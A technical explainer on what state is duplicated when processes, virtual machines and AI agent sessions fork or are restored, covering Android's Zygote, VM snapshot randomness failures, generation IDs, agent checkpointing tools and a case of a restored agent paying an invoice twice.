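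While the phone is idle, Zygote forks a child, which immediately calls exec to get a new memory layout. The child loads the runtime and the libraries, then waits. When the user opens an app, Android loads it into one of these waiting processes. Each process runs only one app, so no two apps started this way share a layout.

Lee and colleagues tested this with five popular apps on a Galaxy Nexus phone running Android 4.2. They also estimated how many guesses an attacker would need to find an address in one app if they knew the matching address in another.

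| | Zygote | Starting from scratch | Morula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average launch time compared with Zygote | – | 3.52 seconds longer | About the same |
| Extra memory per app | – | Similar to Morula | 13.7 MB |
| Guesses needed | 1 | 19,373 | 18,360 |

The apps use extra memory because each now has its own copy of the runtime's working data, and because fewer library pages are identical. Suppose a library stores the address of a function that begins 500 bytes into the library. If the library is loaded at address 1,000,000 in one app and 7,000,000 in another, the stored addresses are 1,000,500 and 7,000,500. The pages that hold them differ, so the kernel needs a separate physical page for each app. Apps can still share pages of code that contain no such addresses.

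Morula also added 29 seconds to booting, when 19 apps start at once and Android has had no idle time to prepare processes. The phone used 297 MB more memory as well. One of the two ways Lee and colleagues reduced this overhead was to stop loading 2,541 runtime classes (units of program code) in advance, since the average app used only 122 of them. Apps then took 0.3 seconds longer to open than with Zygote.

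The other change was to use Morula only for apps that included their own native code, code compiled for the processor, which is more prone to memory bugs. With both changes, the phone booted as fast as with Zygote and used 37 MB more memory. Much of the saving came from leaving 17 of the 19 apps that started at boot with the shared layout, because only two had native code. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that apps without native code could still leak addresses through the system libraries, and recommended this option only for phones that lacked the resources to use Morula for every app.

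### Changing the canary in the child

A server or phone can keep using plain fork and give each child a new canary, but the child cannot change only the reference copy. Suppose a function is still running when the process forks, with the canary 17 on the stack, and the child changes its reference copy to 42. Functions called after the change get 42 and pass their checks. When the older function finishes, the program compares 17 with 42 and stops, although nothing has corrupted the stack.

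DynaGuard, built by Petsios and colleagues, records the location of every canary so that after a fork it can replace them all in the child before the child continues. When the compiler added the necessary code, programs ran 1.2% slower on average. A second version, for programs without available source code, made the changes while the program ran, and programs took about 1.7 times as long to run as the originals.

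Bittau and colleagues suggested a simpler change for servers. The server switches to a new canary just before calling the function that handles a request and restores the old one when the function returns. This would have protected nginx and the test server, but not MySQL, where the bug bypassed the canary.

Android's developers chose to change the canary and make sure that no function checks the old one. They added a call for this to Android's C library. OmniROM's *Expose a function to reset the stack protector for the zygote*, a copy of that change, warns in a code comment that a function already running with a canary can't return after the call. Every function on the way to the fork must therefore run without a canary.

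The developers withdrew their first attempt to use the call in Zygote because Android's compatibility tests failed, according to OmniROM's *Revert "Reset stack guard after fork from Zygote"*. They have since restored it, and the Android Open Source Project's *Stack Protectors* now lists changing the canary for each new process among Zygote's responsibilities. The page also warns that if someone adds a protected function to the code path that leads to the fork, Android can report stack corruption that never happened. The compiler can cause the same false alarm by merging a protected function into an unprotected one. Because of this risk, engineering builds, which developers use for testing, leave the canary unchanged, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Skip resetting the stack protector on eng builds*.

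So Android apps no longer share a canary, but on standard Android they still share a memory layout. The Android Open Source Project's *About the Zygote processes* describes an optional pool of processes that Zygote creates in advance. The pool resembles Morula's, but Zygote creates its processes with fork alone, so they have the same addresses. *Exploring GrapheneOS secure allocator* (Stefanski, 2025) also reports that standard Android apps have the preloaded libraries at identical addresses.

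### Changing the addresses

Addresses are harder to replace than canaries because a running program stores them throughout its memory. If the child moved a library, every stored address that pointed into it would be wrong. Cygwin, which lets Unix programs run on Windows, also needs the layout to stay the same when it imitates fork. It starts a new process and copies the parent's data into it. Baumann and colleagues write that this can fail when address randomisation gives the new process a different layout.

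Bittau and colleagues built a prototype that moved a running program's code and corrected addresses as the program used them. Calling exec is more practical, since it builds a new layout before the program has stored any addresses. A server's main process should call exec after every fork, including the first ones. If it called exec only after a crash, the original workers would still share their secrets. After exec, the workers have to reload their configuration and libraries, and they lose the memory sharing that fork provides.

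GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, uses exec for every new app. On a phone running GrapheneOS, Stefanski found the C library at three different addresses in Zygote and two apps. He says that using exec makes apps launch slightly slower and use more memory. GrapheneOS also raises the number of random bits in its addresses from 24 to 33. Without exec, the extra bits would make the first address harder to guess, but an address leaked from one app would still be valid in the others.

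Lee and colleagues thought that using 13.7 MB of memory per app should not be a significant concern on phones with more than 2 GB. Copperhead, which developed another secure version of Android, considered Morula's pool much less important once Android had a newer runtime that started faster. It also found that Morula's prototype leaked file descriptors.

The developer of DivestOS, a version of Android that also offered exec for new apps, turned it off by default. In the message with the change, *Default disable exec spawning*, the developer wrote that even phones with 4 GB of memory had "usability severely impacted". The message gives no measurements, but it suggests that results from five apps on one phone in 2014 are a poor guide to how exec affects later phones.

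muhomorr (2026) proposed a redesign for GrapheneOS in which Android would fork Zygote as usual, but the child would immediately call exec to become a new Zygote with its own memory layout. The new Zygote would then carry out the commands that the original had received for starting the app. Users could turn this off for individual apps, which would go back to sharing the original Zygote's layout.

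## Virtual machines started twice from one snapshot

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor is software that runs VMs on a physical machine. A snapshot saves a whole VM to files, including its memory, processor registers, disk and device state. The hypervisor can start the VM from these files any number of times, and each copy continues from the next instruction after the snapshot.

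An ordinary fork doesn't copy the kernel, so the kernel can give the child a new PID, wipe marked pages and supply fresh random data. A VM snapshot includes the kernel, so two VMs started from it have the same PIDs and the same state in the kernel's random-number generator. Starting a VM from a snapshot doesn't trigger a fork inside it, so no fork handlers run, and pages marked with MADV_WIPEONFORK keep their contents. There may be no parent either, since the VM that produced the snapshot may have shut down weeks earlier. Any new data has to come through the hypervisor, the hardware or the network.

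### Browsers that sent one secret to two sites

In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek showed that this caused security failures in common software. They began with web browsers because security experts recommended browsing inside a VM and restoring a clean snapshot afterwards.

A browser of that time usually opened an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, by choosing a random secret and sending it encrypted with the site's public key. Both sides then calculated the session's keys from this secret and two values sent unencrypted. If a browser sent the same secret to two sites, the operator of the second could decrypt it and use it to read a recording of the user's traffic with the first.

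Ristenpart and Yilek set up two web servers that recorded each secret they received. They loaded a browser in a VM, took a snapshot, and visited the first server. Then they reset the VM to the snapshot and visited the second. They ran this test three times for each browser, using both the VMware and VirtualBox hypervisors.

| Browser and system in the VM | Same secret to two sites? | Same secret to one site again? | Condition |
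|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 3.5, Windows XP | Always | Always | Fewer than 100 mouse events after the reset |
| Firefox 3.0, Ubuntu | Always | Always | Fewer than 100 mouse events after the reset |
| Chrome 4.0, Ubuntu | Always | Always | One visit to an encrypted site before the snapshot |
| Chrome 3.0, Internet Explorer 6.0 and Safari 4.0, Windows XP | Never | Sometimes | – |

Firefox mixed fresh data into its generator after every 100 mouse events, so users were safe if they moved the mouse far enough before opening a page, but not if they typed the address straight away. Chrome on Ubuntu repeated its secret only if it had visited an encrypted site before Ristenpart and Yilek took the snapshot. The repeats in the last row break the TLS standard but allow no obvious attack, because the site already has the secret.

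### Apache's signing key

The attack on the Apache web server was more serious because it revealed the server's long-term private key. Apache's main process seeded OpenSSL's generator and then forked children to handle requests. Before each encrypted request, the child by default mixed the time in seconds, its PID and part of its stack into the generator. After a reset, the PID and the stack were the same, so only the time could make the generator's output differ.

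If two connections reached the server at the same second on the VM's clock, the server used the same random number in two DSA signatures. An outsider could then calculate the key, much as in the stunnel example. In the first test, one person watched the VM's clock and connected when the minute changed. This worked, so Ristenpart and Yilek wrote a script that tried to connect every tenth of a second around the time of the reset. In each setting, they ran the script five times and checked all ten pairs of runs.

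| Hypervisor | VM corrects its clock? | Physical machine restarted before every run? | Pairs with repeated signing randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 of 10 |
| VMware | No | Yes | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | Yes | 3 of 10 |

In the first row, only the first run followed a restart, and it was slower than the others. The other four runs matched each other, which makes six matching pairs. Correcting the clock should have prevented the attack, but the VMs often started answering requests before correcting it. VMware corrected the clock in time in only one of its two settings.

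These attacks work only if the snapshot includes memory. Cloud companies at the time mostly offered copies of the disk alone. A VM started from a disk copy has to boot, so its programs seed their random number generators again.

### Linux's own generator

A program could try to avoid the problem by requesting random data from the kernel just before using it. Ristenpart and Yilek doubted that this would be enough, because a reset also restores the kernel's earlier state. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, by Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues, confirmed in 2014 that it was not enough.

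Linux collected unpredictable data, such as the timing of hardware events, in an input pool. It passed data to the generator behind `/dev/urandom` only when it estimated that the pool held at least 192 bits of entropy. Until then, two VMs started from the same snapshot could produce the same output, no matter how many new events each had collected. Everspaugh and colleagues lowered the estimate below this threshold and took snapshots. On VMware, every snapshot then gave repeated output throughout a 30-second test. When another program kept draining the pool, the repeats lasted throughout a 120-second test.

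A full pool did not always prevent repeated outputs, because new events waited in a small buffer before entering the pool. On the hypervisor Xen, seven of eight usable snapshots repeated at least the first output after a reset. The longest run of repeats lasted 1.7 seconds.

Everspaugh and colleagues next tested whether this could expose real keys. They started each of 27 snapshots twice and had OpenSSL create an RSA key immediately after each start. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. For one snapshot, the two keys had a prime in common, which is enough to break both. To take an example with small numbers, if the public products are 77 and 91, anyone can find their common factor, 7, and divide by it to get the other primes, 11 and 13.

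Most of the other snapshots avoided identical keys only by accident, because OpenSSL also mixed leftover memory into its seed and address randomisation changed that memory's contents. When Everspaugh and colleagues switched address randomisation off, 23 of 30 snapshots produced two identical private keys. FreeBSD and Windows 7 also repeated random output after a reset, and on Windows some repeats still appeared after half an hour.

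### Hedged cryptography

Ristenpart and Yilek proposed making cryptographic operations less dependent on fresh randomness, an approach known as hedging. Before an operation uses random bits $R$, it combines them with its own inputs:

$$R' = \text{HMAC}(R,\ \text{operation name},\ \text{inputs})$$

HMAC is a hash function that takes a key, which here is $R$. The operation then uses $R'$ in place of $R$. Hedging applies to both signatures and encryption. For a signature, the inputs include the private key and the message, as in the nonce formula that Adamantiadis preferred. Hedged signatures stay secure even if an attacker chooses $R$. With ordinary secret-key encryption, such an attacker learns only whether two messages are identical.

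Hedging does not require the recipient to change anything, and the OpenSSL version added little overhead. Like the nonce formulas, hedging does little for a program creating a new long-term key. It also does nothing for duplicated values outside cryptographic operations.

### Why Amazon wanted clones

Amazon's cloud service AWS Lambda runs a customer's code, called a function, when a request arrives. If no copy is running, Lambda must start one. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small VM takes 700 to 1,300 milliseconds to boot with standard management software. The program inside could need several more seconds to get ready.

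A provider can do all this once, take a snapshot, and start every later copy from it. Brooker and colleagues at Amazon reported restores in as little as 4 milliseconds with Firecracker, the company's hypervisor for small VMs. Users wait longer than that, because much of the memory stays on disk until the program uses it. Ustiugov and colleagues found that functions restored from snapshots took 95% longer to run, on average, than functions already in memory.

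For Ristenpart and Yilek, starting a VM twice was something a user or administrator might happen to do. Lambda does it on purpose, and on a large scale. As Brooker (2022) puts it, the clones "contain the same CPU, the same memory, and even the same CPU registers". Several kinds of software then fail:

- Programs label database entries and requests with random identifiers. Clones can produce the same identifiers, so one clone's entry may collide with another's, and the logs of two requests become mixed.
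- Cryptographic code can use a nonce twice.
- After a failed request, programs often wait a random time before trying again, so that they don't all return at once. Clones can choose the same delay and overload the server together.
- Two clones may continue one network connection, with conflicts like those between a parent and child that share one.

### Detecting a restore

The hypervisor performs the restore, so it can record inside the VM that one happened. VmGenId, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012, is a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor replaces when it starts a VM from a snapshot. Microsoft's *Virtual machine generation identifier* tells developers to store the number and compare it with the current one before a sensitive step, such as committing a change to a database. The check can miss a restore if someone took the snapshot in the brief interval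 between the comparison and the commit.

Brooker and colleagues presented two more interfaces. With MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, a program marks pages that the kernel fills with zeros when the VM suspends, so the secrets on those pages never enter the snapshot and every clone finds the pages empty. SysGenId is a counter that changes with every restore and that any program can read from its own memory. SysGenId also lets the provider's control software wait until all programs have reacted before it sends the clone any work.

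Linux first adopted VmGenId only for the kernel. Donenfeld (2022), in *VM fork detection for RNG*, described Amazon's earlier proposal for informing programs as complicated and "evidently abandoned", and submitted a simpler change that makes the kernel reseed its random number generator when the VmGenId changes. Linux has included this change since version 5.18. A program can still request random bytes in the brief interval between the restart and the reseed.

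This left generators inside programs and libraries unchanged. Since version 6.8, Linux has also notified programs when the number changes. In the talk *#snapsafety*, Amazon engineer Chalios (2024) points out that this suits programs that already wait for events, but a cryptographic library usually has no event loop to receive the notification.

In February 2026, Linux's networking developers accepted a change that suits libraries better. It adds a generation counter to VMClock, a device that helps VMs keep correct time (Itazuri 2026, in *ptp*). If the hypervisor supports the counter, a library can map the device's page into memory and check the counter before each use, as with SysGenId. Unlike SysGenId, VMClock has no way to wait for every program to react. Amazon's current instructions to Lambda developers mention neither SysGenId nor MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND.

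### What developers still have to do

Firecracker now supports VmGenId and, according to its *random for clones*, writes a new number and notifies the VM on every restore. For customers of SnapStart, the Lambda feature that uses snapshots, AWS's *Handling uniqueness with Lambda SnapStart* says that the kernel's random number generator is reseeded and lists library versions that are safe. Developers must still create unique identifiers and secrets after the restore, and SnapStart can run their code just before the snapshot and just after each restore. Developers who supply their own system image must also check its cryptographic libraries themselves. A Rust program that uses the common generator `ThreadRng`, for example, has to reseed it explicitly.

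Two of the page's own examples fail to guarantee unique values. The Python example creates a "unique number" between 1 and 10,000 after the restore. Among 100 clones, the chance that at least two get the same number is about 39%. The .NET example calls `new Guid()` to give each clone a new identifier, but this always returns all zeros. `Guid.NewGuid()` generates a random identifier.

AWS's *Working with snapshots*, written for a newer service that gives customers whole VMs, states that a snapshot also includes open network connections and file descriptors. It recommends that programs check each connection after starting and reconnect if necessary.

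Chalios argued that a notice after the restore comes too late to protect some secrets. Suppose a program gets an encryption key from a correctly reseeded kernel and starts a TLS session, and then someone takes a snapshot. Every clone has that key. Each clone receives a notice, but the original VM does not, so it keeps using a key that the clones also have. Chalios therefore proposed bringing the system to a quiet state before the snapshot, with no TLS sessions open, and resuming normal work only after every component has reacted to the restore. Fork handlers similarly prepare before the copy and make repairs after it.

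### When is a VM the same VM?

Brooker and colleagues ask this question because a hypervisor needs a rule for when to change the number. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, a specification for hypervisor and operating-system developers, gives the following one:

| New generation ID | Same generation ID |
|---|---|
| Starting from a snapshot | Pausing and resuming |
| Restoring a backup | Shutting down or rebooting |
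| Cloning, copying or importing the VM | Rebooting or upgrading the physical machine |
| Switching to a replacement after a disaster | Live migration, or a switch to a standby with no loss of state |

VMware's *Active Directory* has a similar list for its own hypervisor.

The rule does not depend on how much of the VM survives. A reboot clears the memory but leaves the ID unchanged. The ID also stays the same in a live migration, in which the hypervisor copies a running VM to another physical machine and stops the old one. Until the old VM stops, this is much the same work as cloning, but only one VM continues afterward.

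The ID also changes when a single VM is restored from a backup, because the VM has gone back in time relative to everyone it dealt with. For example, a VM may have given out order numbers 501 to 540 between last night's backup and a disk failure. If an administrator restores that backup, the VM would give out the same numbers again.

A generation ID therefore can't serve as a VM's permanent name. Suppose VM A has ID 17 when an administrator takes a snapshot, and it keeps that ID as it continues running. Two clones started from the snapshot get IDs 42 and 88. If the administrator later returns A to the snapshot, its ID becomes 63. The company may still call it A, bill the same customer for it and reach it at the same address, but a program that had stored 17 as the VM's name would no longer find a match. The IDs also don't show that VMs 42, 63 and 88 all started from the same snapshot. If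 the current ID matches the one a program stored, this means only that the hypervisor has not started this VM from an earlier or copied state since the program stored it.

Even that conclusion covers only what the hypervisor does. The generation ID doesn't change when a program inside the VM forks or returns to a state it saved itself.

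## What current agent systems copy when they fork

An agent's conversation may be in a database, its files on a laptop and its tools in a rented sandbox. No single kernel or hypervisor controls all three, so a system that forks agents usually copies only the parts it manages. The two continuations still share the rest, intentionally or not.

### Conversation, files or the whole sandbox

Wu and colleagues describe in detail five systems that cover their three kinds of checkpoint. LangGraph and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, and E2B rents out sandboxes.

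| System | What the checkpoint contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, steps still to run | Workspace files, running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress and results, the agents' memory | Workspace files, running programs |
| Hermes | Project files up to 10 MB each | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere, most of the conversation |
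| Cline | All workspace files, linked to a point in the task history | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere |
| E2B | The sandbox's files, memory and running processes | Everything outside the sandbox, including the harness if it runs elsewhere |

Developers can start several branches from one LangGraph or E2B checkpoint, while Hermes and Cline use theirs to go back.

LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each round of steps. A branch from an earlier checkpoint repeats everything after that point, including model and tool calls. If the data-cleaning agent forked this way, each branch would have its own message history, but both would write to the same local report. By default, CrewAI saves a checkpoint whenever a task finishes. After a restore, it does not repeat finished tasks.

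Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. If the user restores only the files, the conversation still describes edits that the files no longer contain. Such mismatches can be dangerous when an agent relies on an earlier check or approval.

E2B briefly pauses a sandbox to take a snapshot, then resumes it. *TimeTravelContainer* says these snapshots leave out process memory, but Wu and colleagues, who tested restores on E2B, say the snapshots include it.

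### Forking a session in Claude Code and Codex

The `/branch` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copies the conversation so far and switches the running program to the copy, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*. The original stays on disk, and the user can reopen it later. Unix on the PDP-7 forked in much the same way.

Because the program never restarts, its live state goes to the branch. Commands already running in the background send their output there rather than to the original session, and any permission the user granted "for this session" still applies. If the user instead forks with the `--fork-session` option, a new process starts without those permissions, and the user has to approve the actions again.

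Neither command copies the files. Anthropic warns developers that a fork's edits are visible to every session in the same directory. If a session has read `login.py` and a fork then rewrites it, the original session's context still contains the old text.

Branches have also shared files that users might expect to be separate. *Claude Code /branch Command for Session Decision Trees* (2026), a third-party note, mentions that a March 2026 update fixed a bug in which branches used the same plan file. The mix-up is more obvious when a user opens one session in two terminals without forking, because messages from both go into one transcript.

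OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar `/fork` command. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, it copies the conversation into a new thread with its own ID and leaves the original transcript unchanged. Another command, `/side`, starts a temporary fork for a quick question. The entry for `/fork` doesn't specify what happens to files or permissions. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* states that a resumed session keeps its earlier approvals, but resuming continues a session rather than copying it.

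### Does the model learn that it is a copy?

A Unix program can tell parent from child by fork's return value. Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe any equivalent message to the model when a user forks a session. Claude Code prints both session IDs for the user, but Anthropic doesn't state whether the model sees them. In practice, the user's next message directs the branch. If that message doesn't mention the other session, the model may have no explanation for files that change while it works.

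Claude Code also has forked subagents, which work on a side task and report back. Users can start one with `/subtask`, and Claude can start one on its own, an option Anthropic turned on by default for interactive sessions in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026*, 2026). According to Anthropic, a forked subagent starts with the same instructions, tools, model and history as its parent. Only its final result returns to the parent's conversation, and it cannot fork again. It edits the same files as the parent unless Claude asks for a worktree, which is a separate working directory for the same repository.

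A forked subagent at least receives its own task. *Fork Mechanism*, an independent analysis of Claude Code, reports that the copied context ends with a "fork directive". Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar feature in Alibaba's coding agent, where each fork gets the same history followed by its own instruction, such as "Research A". Everything before that instruction is identical, so the instruction distinguishes the forks, much as fork's return value distinguishes parent from child.

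### A "fork" that starts with an empty context

Some systems use "fork" for something closer to exec. In *Quine*, Ke (2026) built agents that run as ordinary Unix processes, with four tools named `sh`, `fork`, `exec` and `exit`. Quine's `fork` starts a child with a new PID, a new mission and an empty context. The child inherits the parent's environment variables, which are short named settings, and can read the same files. One passage in the paper also lists "context history" as inherited, but the diagram and a later description both show the child starting with a fresh context.

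In Unix terms, Quine's `fork` is a fork followed immediately by exec. The child runs the same program as its parent but keeps none of the parent's working memory. This suits Ke's purpose of dividing a problem too large for one context. In one trial, an agent had eight turns to find the only meaningful text among 1,000 files. It started ten children, some of which started their own, for a total of 36 sessions.

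Quine's `exec` clears the context too, but keeps the PID and, by default, the mission. An agent running out of context can save notes in environment variables or files, call `exec` and continue the same job. Ke reports nine such restarts while one agent worked through 178,000 tokens.

"Fork" is ambiguous even within one product. In Claude Code, a forked subagent inherits the whole conversation, but a skill (a set of saved instructions) with the setting `context: fork` runs in a subagent that inherits none of it. LangChain names the two options more clearly, using "fork" for subagents that receive the parent's history and "isolated" for those that receive only their task.

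### Separate workspaces, and one winner

When two branches edit the same directory, each can overwrite the other's work. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file system called BranchFS to prevent this. Suppose an agent wants to try three fixes for a bug:

1. BranchFS makes the original workspace read-only and creates three branches of it. At first, all three branches read the original files.
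2. When a branch first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into that branch's private layer. If the branch deletes a file, BranchFS records the deletion there. The other branches see neither change.
3. The first branch whose fix passes the tests commits. BranchFS applies its changes to the original workspace and invalidates the other two branches.

Because the original is read-only and only one branch wins, nobody has to merge conflicting edits. A branch can also have its own branches, each of which commits to the branch above it. However, the first fix to finish can displace a better one that would have finished a minute later. Wang and Zheng's accompanying library therefore also offers a mode that runs all the candidates and commits the one with the highest score.

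BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds to create a branch on a computer with a six-core laptop processor, whether the workspace held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Reading a large file slowed to 1,655 MB per second from the usual 8,800, but a mode that lets programs read unchanged files directly raised this to 7,236. Writing was slightly faster than on the ordinary file system, but only because BranchFS ignores requests to force data onto the disk before the commit. These delays are short compared with a call to the model, which Wang and Zheng say takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

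BranchFS copies files but not running programs. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call, `branch()`, that would also separate the branches' processes, optionally copy their memory, and stop the remaining branches once one commits. They had not yet built it. BranchFS also cannot cancel an email sent by a branch whose changes are later discarded. Even files are not fully separated, because a link inside the workspace that points to an absolute path outside it still leads every branch to the same file.

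### Copying a sandbox while it runs

An agent working in a large design program may need a copy of the program's memory as well. *TimeTravelContainer* describes an NVIDIA system that copies a running container, including its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. The system builds on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel. Because gVisor keeps the records a kernel would normally keep, the system can copy them without changing the real kernel. The copies share memory through copy-on-write.

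Unlike Unix fork, this copies every thread, as forkall would. Most of the objection to forkall doesn't apply because each copy has its own files and internal connections, but duplicate threads can still repeat work outside the container.

The NVIDIA researchers tested the system on chip-design software. Copying a session the usual way meant saving it to disk and loading it into a new process, which took 86.5 seconds for one design. The new system took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the time fell from 185.7 seconds to 3.01. The memory savings depended on how many copies there were and how much they had changed:

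| Design | Copies | Memory with separate copies | Memory with sharing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, just after copying | 6 | 25.1 GB | 7.5 GB | 70% |
| Smaller, after more work | 6 | 27.9 GB | 12.2 GB | 56% |
| Larger, after more work | 6 | 62.4 GB | 40.9 GB | 34% |
| Larger, after more work | 2 | 20.5 GB | 15.5 GB | 24% |

The 31–72% range in the paper's abstract leaves out the last case. In a test with another design program, ten rounds of repairs on the largest design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7. The researchers replayed fixed actions without calling a model, so a real agent would save a smaller share of its total time.

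*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) copies live containers to train agents by trial and error. A common training method, GRPO, runs several attempts at each task and compares their scores. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, and at 4 GB each, 256 sandboxes would fill 1 TB of memory. BunshinRL starts the attempts from one prepared sandbox and shares the memory pages that they haven't changed. Unlike NVIDIA's system, it requires an addition to the Linux kernel.

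In tests on desktop tasks, peak memory was 30% lower than with CRIU, a tool that saves processes to disk and restores them as separate copies. On shopping-site tasks, it was 43% lower than with AgentENV, which copies small VMs. Huang and colleagues also report that a round of attempts took 23% less time. Part of that reduction comes from reusing saved sandboxes when a new attempt begins with the same tool calls as an earlier one, and from running likely tool calls before the model issues them. In a separate comparison, these two techniques shortened a round from 20.8 minutes to 17.0.

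When both ends of a live connection are inside the container, as with a browser and a local server, Huang and colleagues' system gives each copy its own working version. It closes connections to outside servers at the fork, and each copy opens new ones, as the documentation for database libraries recommends after a Unix fork. Otherwise, a remote server might carry out an operation twice. *TimeTravelContainer* describes copying internal connections but gives no rule for outside ones.

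Neither paper discusses random-number generators, but both systems copy any generator state in a program's memory. In Huang and colleagues' system, programs keep their PIDs and do not call fork themselves, so neither a PID check nor a fork handler should trigger a reseed. A program that asks the kernel for each random number should be safe there, because all the containers use the same real kernel. Whether such a program is safe in NVIDIA's system depends on how its imitation kernel supplies random data after a copy, which the paper does not explain.

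### Sharing inside the model server

Branches can also share memory on the server that runs the model. For each token it reads, the model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two branches with the same first 1,000 tokens can share the keys and values for those tokens.

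When two branches share their first 1,000 tokens, a server can store the computed results for those tokens once. If one branch then adds 20 tokens and the other adds 30, the server stores results for 1,050 tokens instead of 2,050. This resembles copy-on-write, except that the branches usually add new results after the shared part instead of overwriting it. If the stored results are lost, the server can compute them again from the text.

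The blog post *How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings* gives an example in which three subagents each inherit 100,000 tokens. This input would normally be billed as 300,000 tokens, but Anthropic charges 90% less for text whose results it has already stored, so the inherited text costs as much as 30,000 tokens at full price. The text has to match exactly from the beginning, because a changed word near the start forces the server to recompute the results for everything after it.

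This discount affects how developers build forks. Anthropic gives a forked subagent the same instructions and tool definitions as its parent, so the subagent's first request can use the stored results. Qwen follows the shared history with placeholder tool results and ends with the fork's own instruction. In LangChain, a forked subagent loses the discount if it uses a different model from its parent. A notice telling the model that it is a copy would add little cost at the end of the context, but putting it at the beginning would make the server process the whole conversation again.

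### Same seed or different seeds

Two branches with identical contexts can make different choices. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server usually uses a random number to pick one. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent forks just before it decides what to do with duplicate records. To simplify, the model gives "delete" a probability of 60% and "merge" 40%, and the server picks "delete" if the random number is below 0.6. With a shared seed, both branches might draw 0.37 and choose "delete". Their contexts still match, so they also make the same next choice. They continue to match until a tool result or a message differs, and the user pays twice for one attempt. (Small numerical differences on the server can sometimes separate them sooner.)

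With separate seeds, one branch might draw 0.37 and delete while the other draws 0.82 and merges. By chance, both choose "delete" 36% of the time and both choose "merge" 16% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time. The chance that they agree on all of ten independent choices like this is about 0.1%. If the server always picks the most probable token, the seed has no effect, and only a different instruction or tool result will separate the branches.

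Once their contexts differ, two branches with the same seed can make different choices. If one branch's instructions raise the probability of "merge" to 70%, that branch now picks "delete" only when the random number is below 0.3. A draw of 0.37 then gives "merge" in that branch and "delete" in the other. Sharing a seed can help someone compare two instructions, because the difference cannot come from a different draw at that step.

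The generator that makes these draws normally runs on the model server, so copying the agent's sandbox does not copy it. But if the harness sends a fixed seed with every request, a fork copies that setting and both branches send the same seed. The harness can avoid this by adding the branch's number to a base seed, as PyTorch does for its workers.

A restored agent may also choose differently when it repeats a step. Wu and colleagues list the model's random choices among the things that can change.

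GRPO training needs attempts that differ. If eight attempts started from the same state with the same seed and received the same tool results, they would produce the same actions and score, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Separate seeds may not be enough if the attempts share stored tool results. Huang and colleagues caution that reusing one result for several attempts can change what the model learns when that result is partly random.

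## Agents that paid twice or reused an approval

When a harness restores an agent, it runs the agent again from a saved state that the agent has already continued from once. A restore is therefore a fork whose first branch has ended. Nothing from that branch remains in the agent's context, but the changes it made outside the saved state are still there.

If the agent paid an invoice after the save, its restored context shows the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. A system can restore its own earlier state but can't take back output it has already sent, which distributed systems researchers call the output commit problem.

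### How 500 dollars became 1,000

Ordinary software has a standard defence against paying twice. The program attaches an identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request and sends the same key whenever it repeats that request. The server stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without acting again. If a program gets no reply to "pay Bob, key 7F3A", it can send the message ten more times and Bob will still get only one payment.

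Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a restore gets around this defence:

1. The harness saves the agent's state.
2. The agent makes up a long random reference number and asks the bank to send Bob 500 dollars. The bank pays.
3. The agent asks a receipt service to confirm the payment. A malformed reply crashes the agent, and the harness restores the saved state.
4. The agent's context now contains neither the payment nor the reference number, so the agent makes up a new one and asks the bank to send Bob 500 dollars.
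5. The bank's server finds no earlier request with that number and pays again. Bob has 1,000 dollars.

The bank's records show two ordinary payments with different references, so the mistake is hard to spot afterwards. In the example, Bob runs the receipt service, and each crash could bring him another 500 dollars.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, against a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. The agent duplicated the action in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. This is strong evidence that the restore caused the duplicates in this setup, but the test used few trials, one fairly small model and no real services. The paper proposes a log that a second model compares with each new request, but this remedy did not yet exist.

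Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to how language models work. They argue that a conventional program repeats its request exactly, while a model composes a new one, which can differ even if the server always picks the most probable token. This is only part of the explanation, because any program that draws a random key after the save will draw a different one after a restore. Software designed for replay records such values for this reason. With a model, the rest of the request may change too.

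### Too similar and too different

PostgreSQL's and stunnel's child processes failed because they produced the same value where each needed its own. The restored agent fails because it produces a new value where it needed the old one. What a copy should do with a value depends on what the value is for:

| Value | Retry after a restore | Two branches that should both act |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce for a signature | New, unless the message is identical | New for each branch, unless the message is identical |
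| Idempotency key | The same as before | New for each branch |

Reseeding a random-number generator after a restore prevents nonce reuse, but it also means that a payment reference number drawn after the restore will not match the earlier one. If the agent had chosen the number before the save, the number would still be in its context after the restore, so the agent could send it again and the bank would recognise the repeat.

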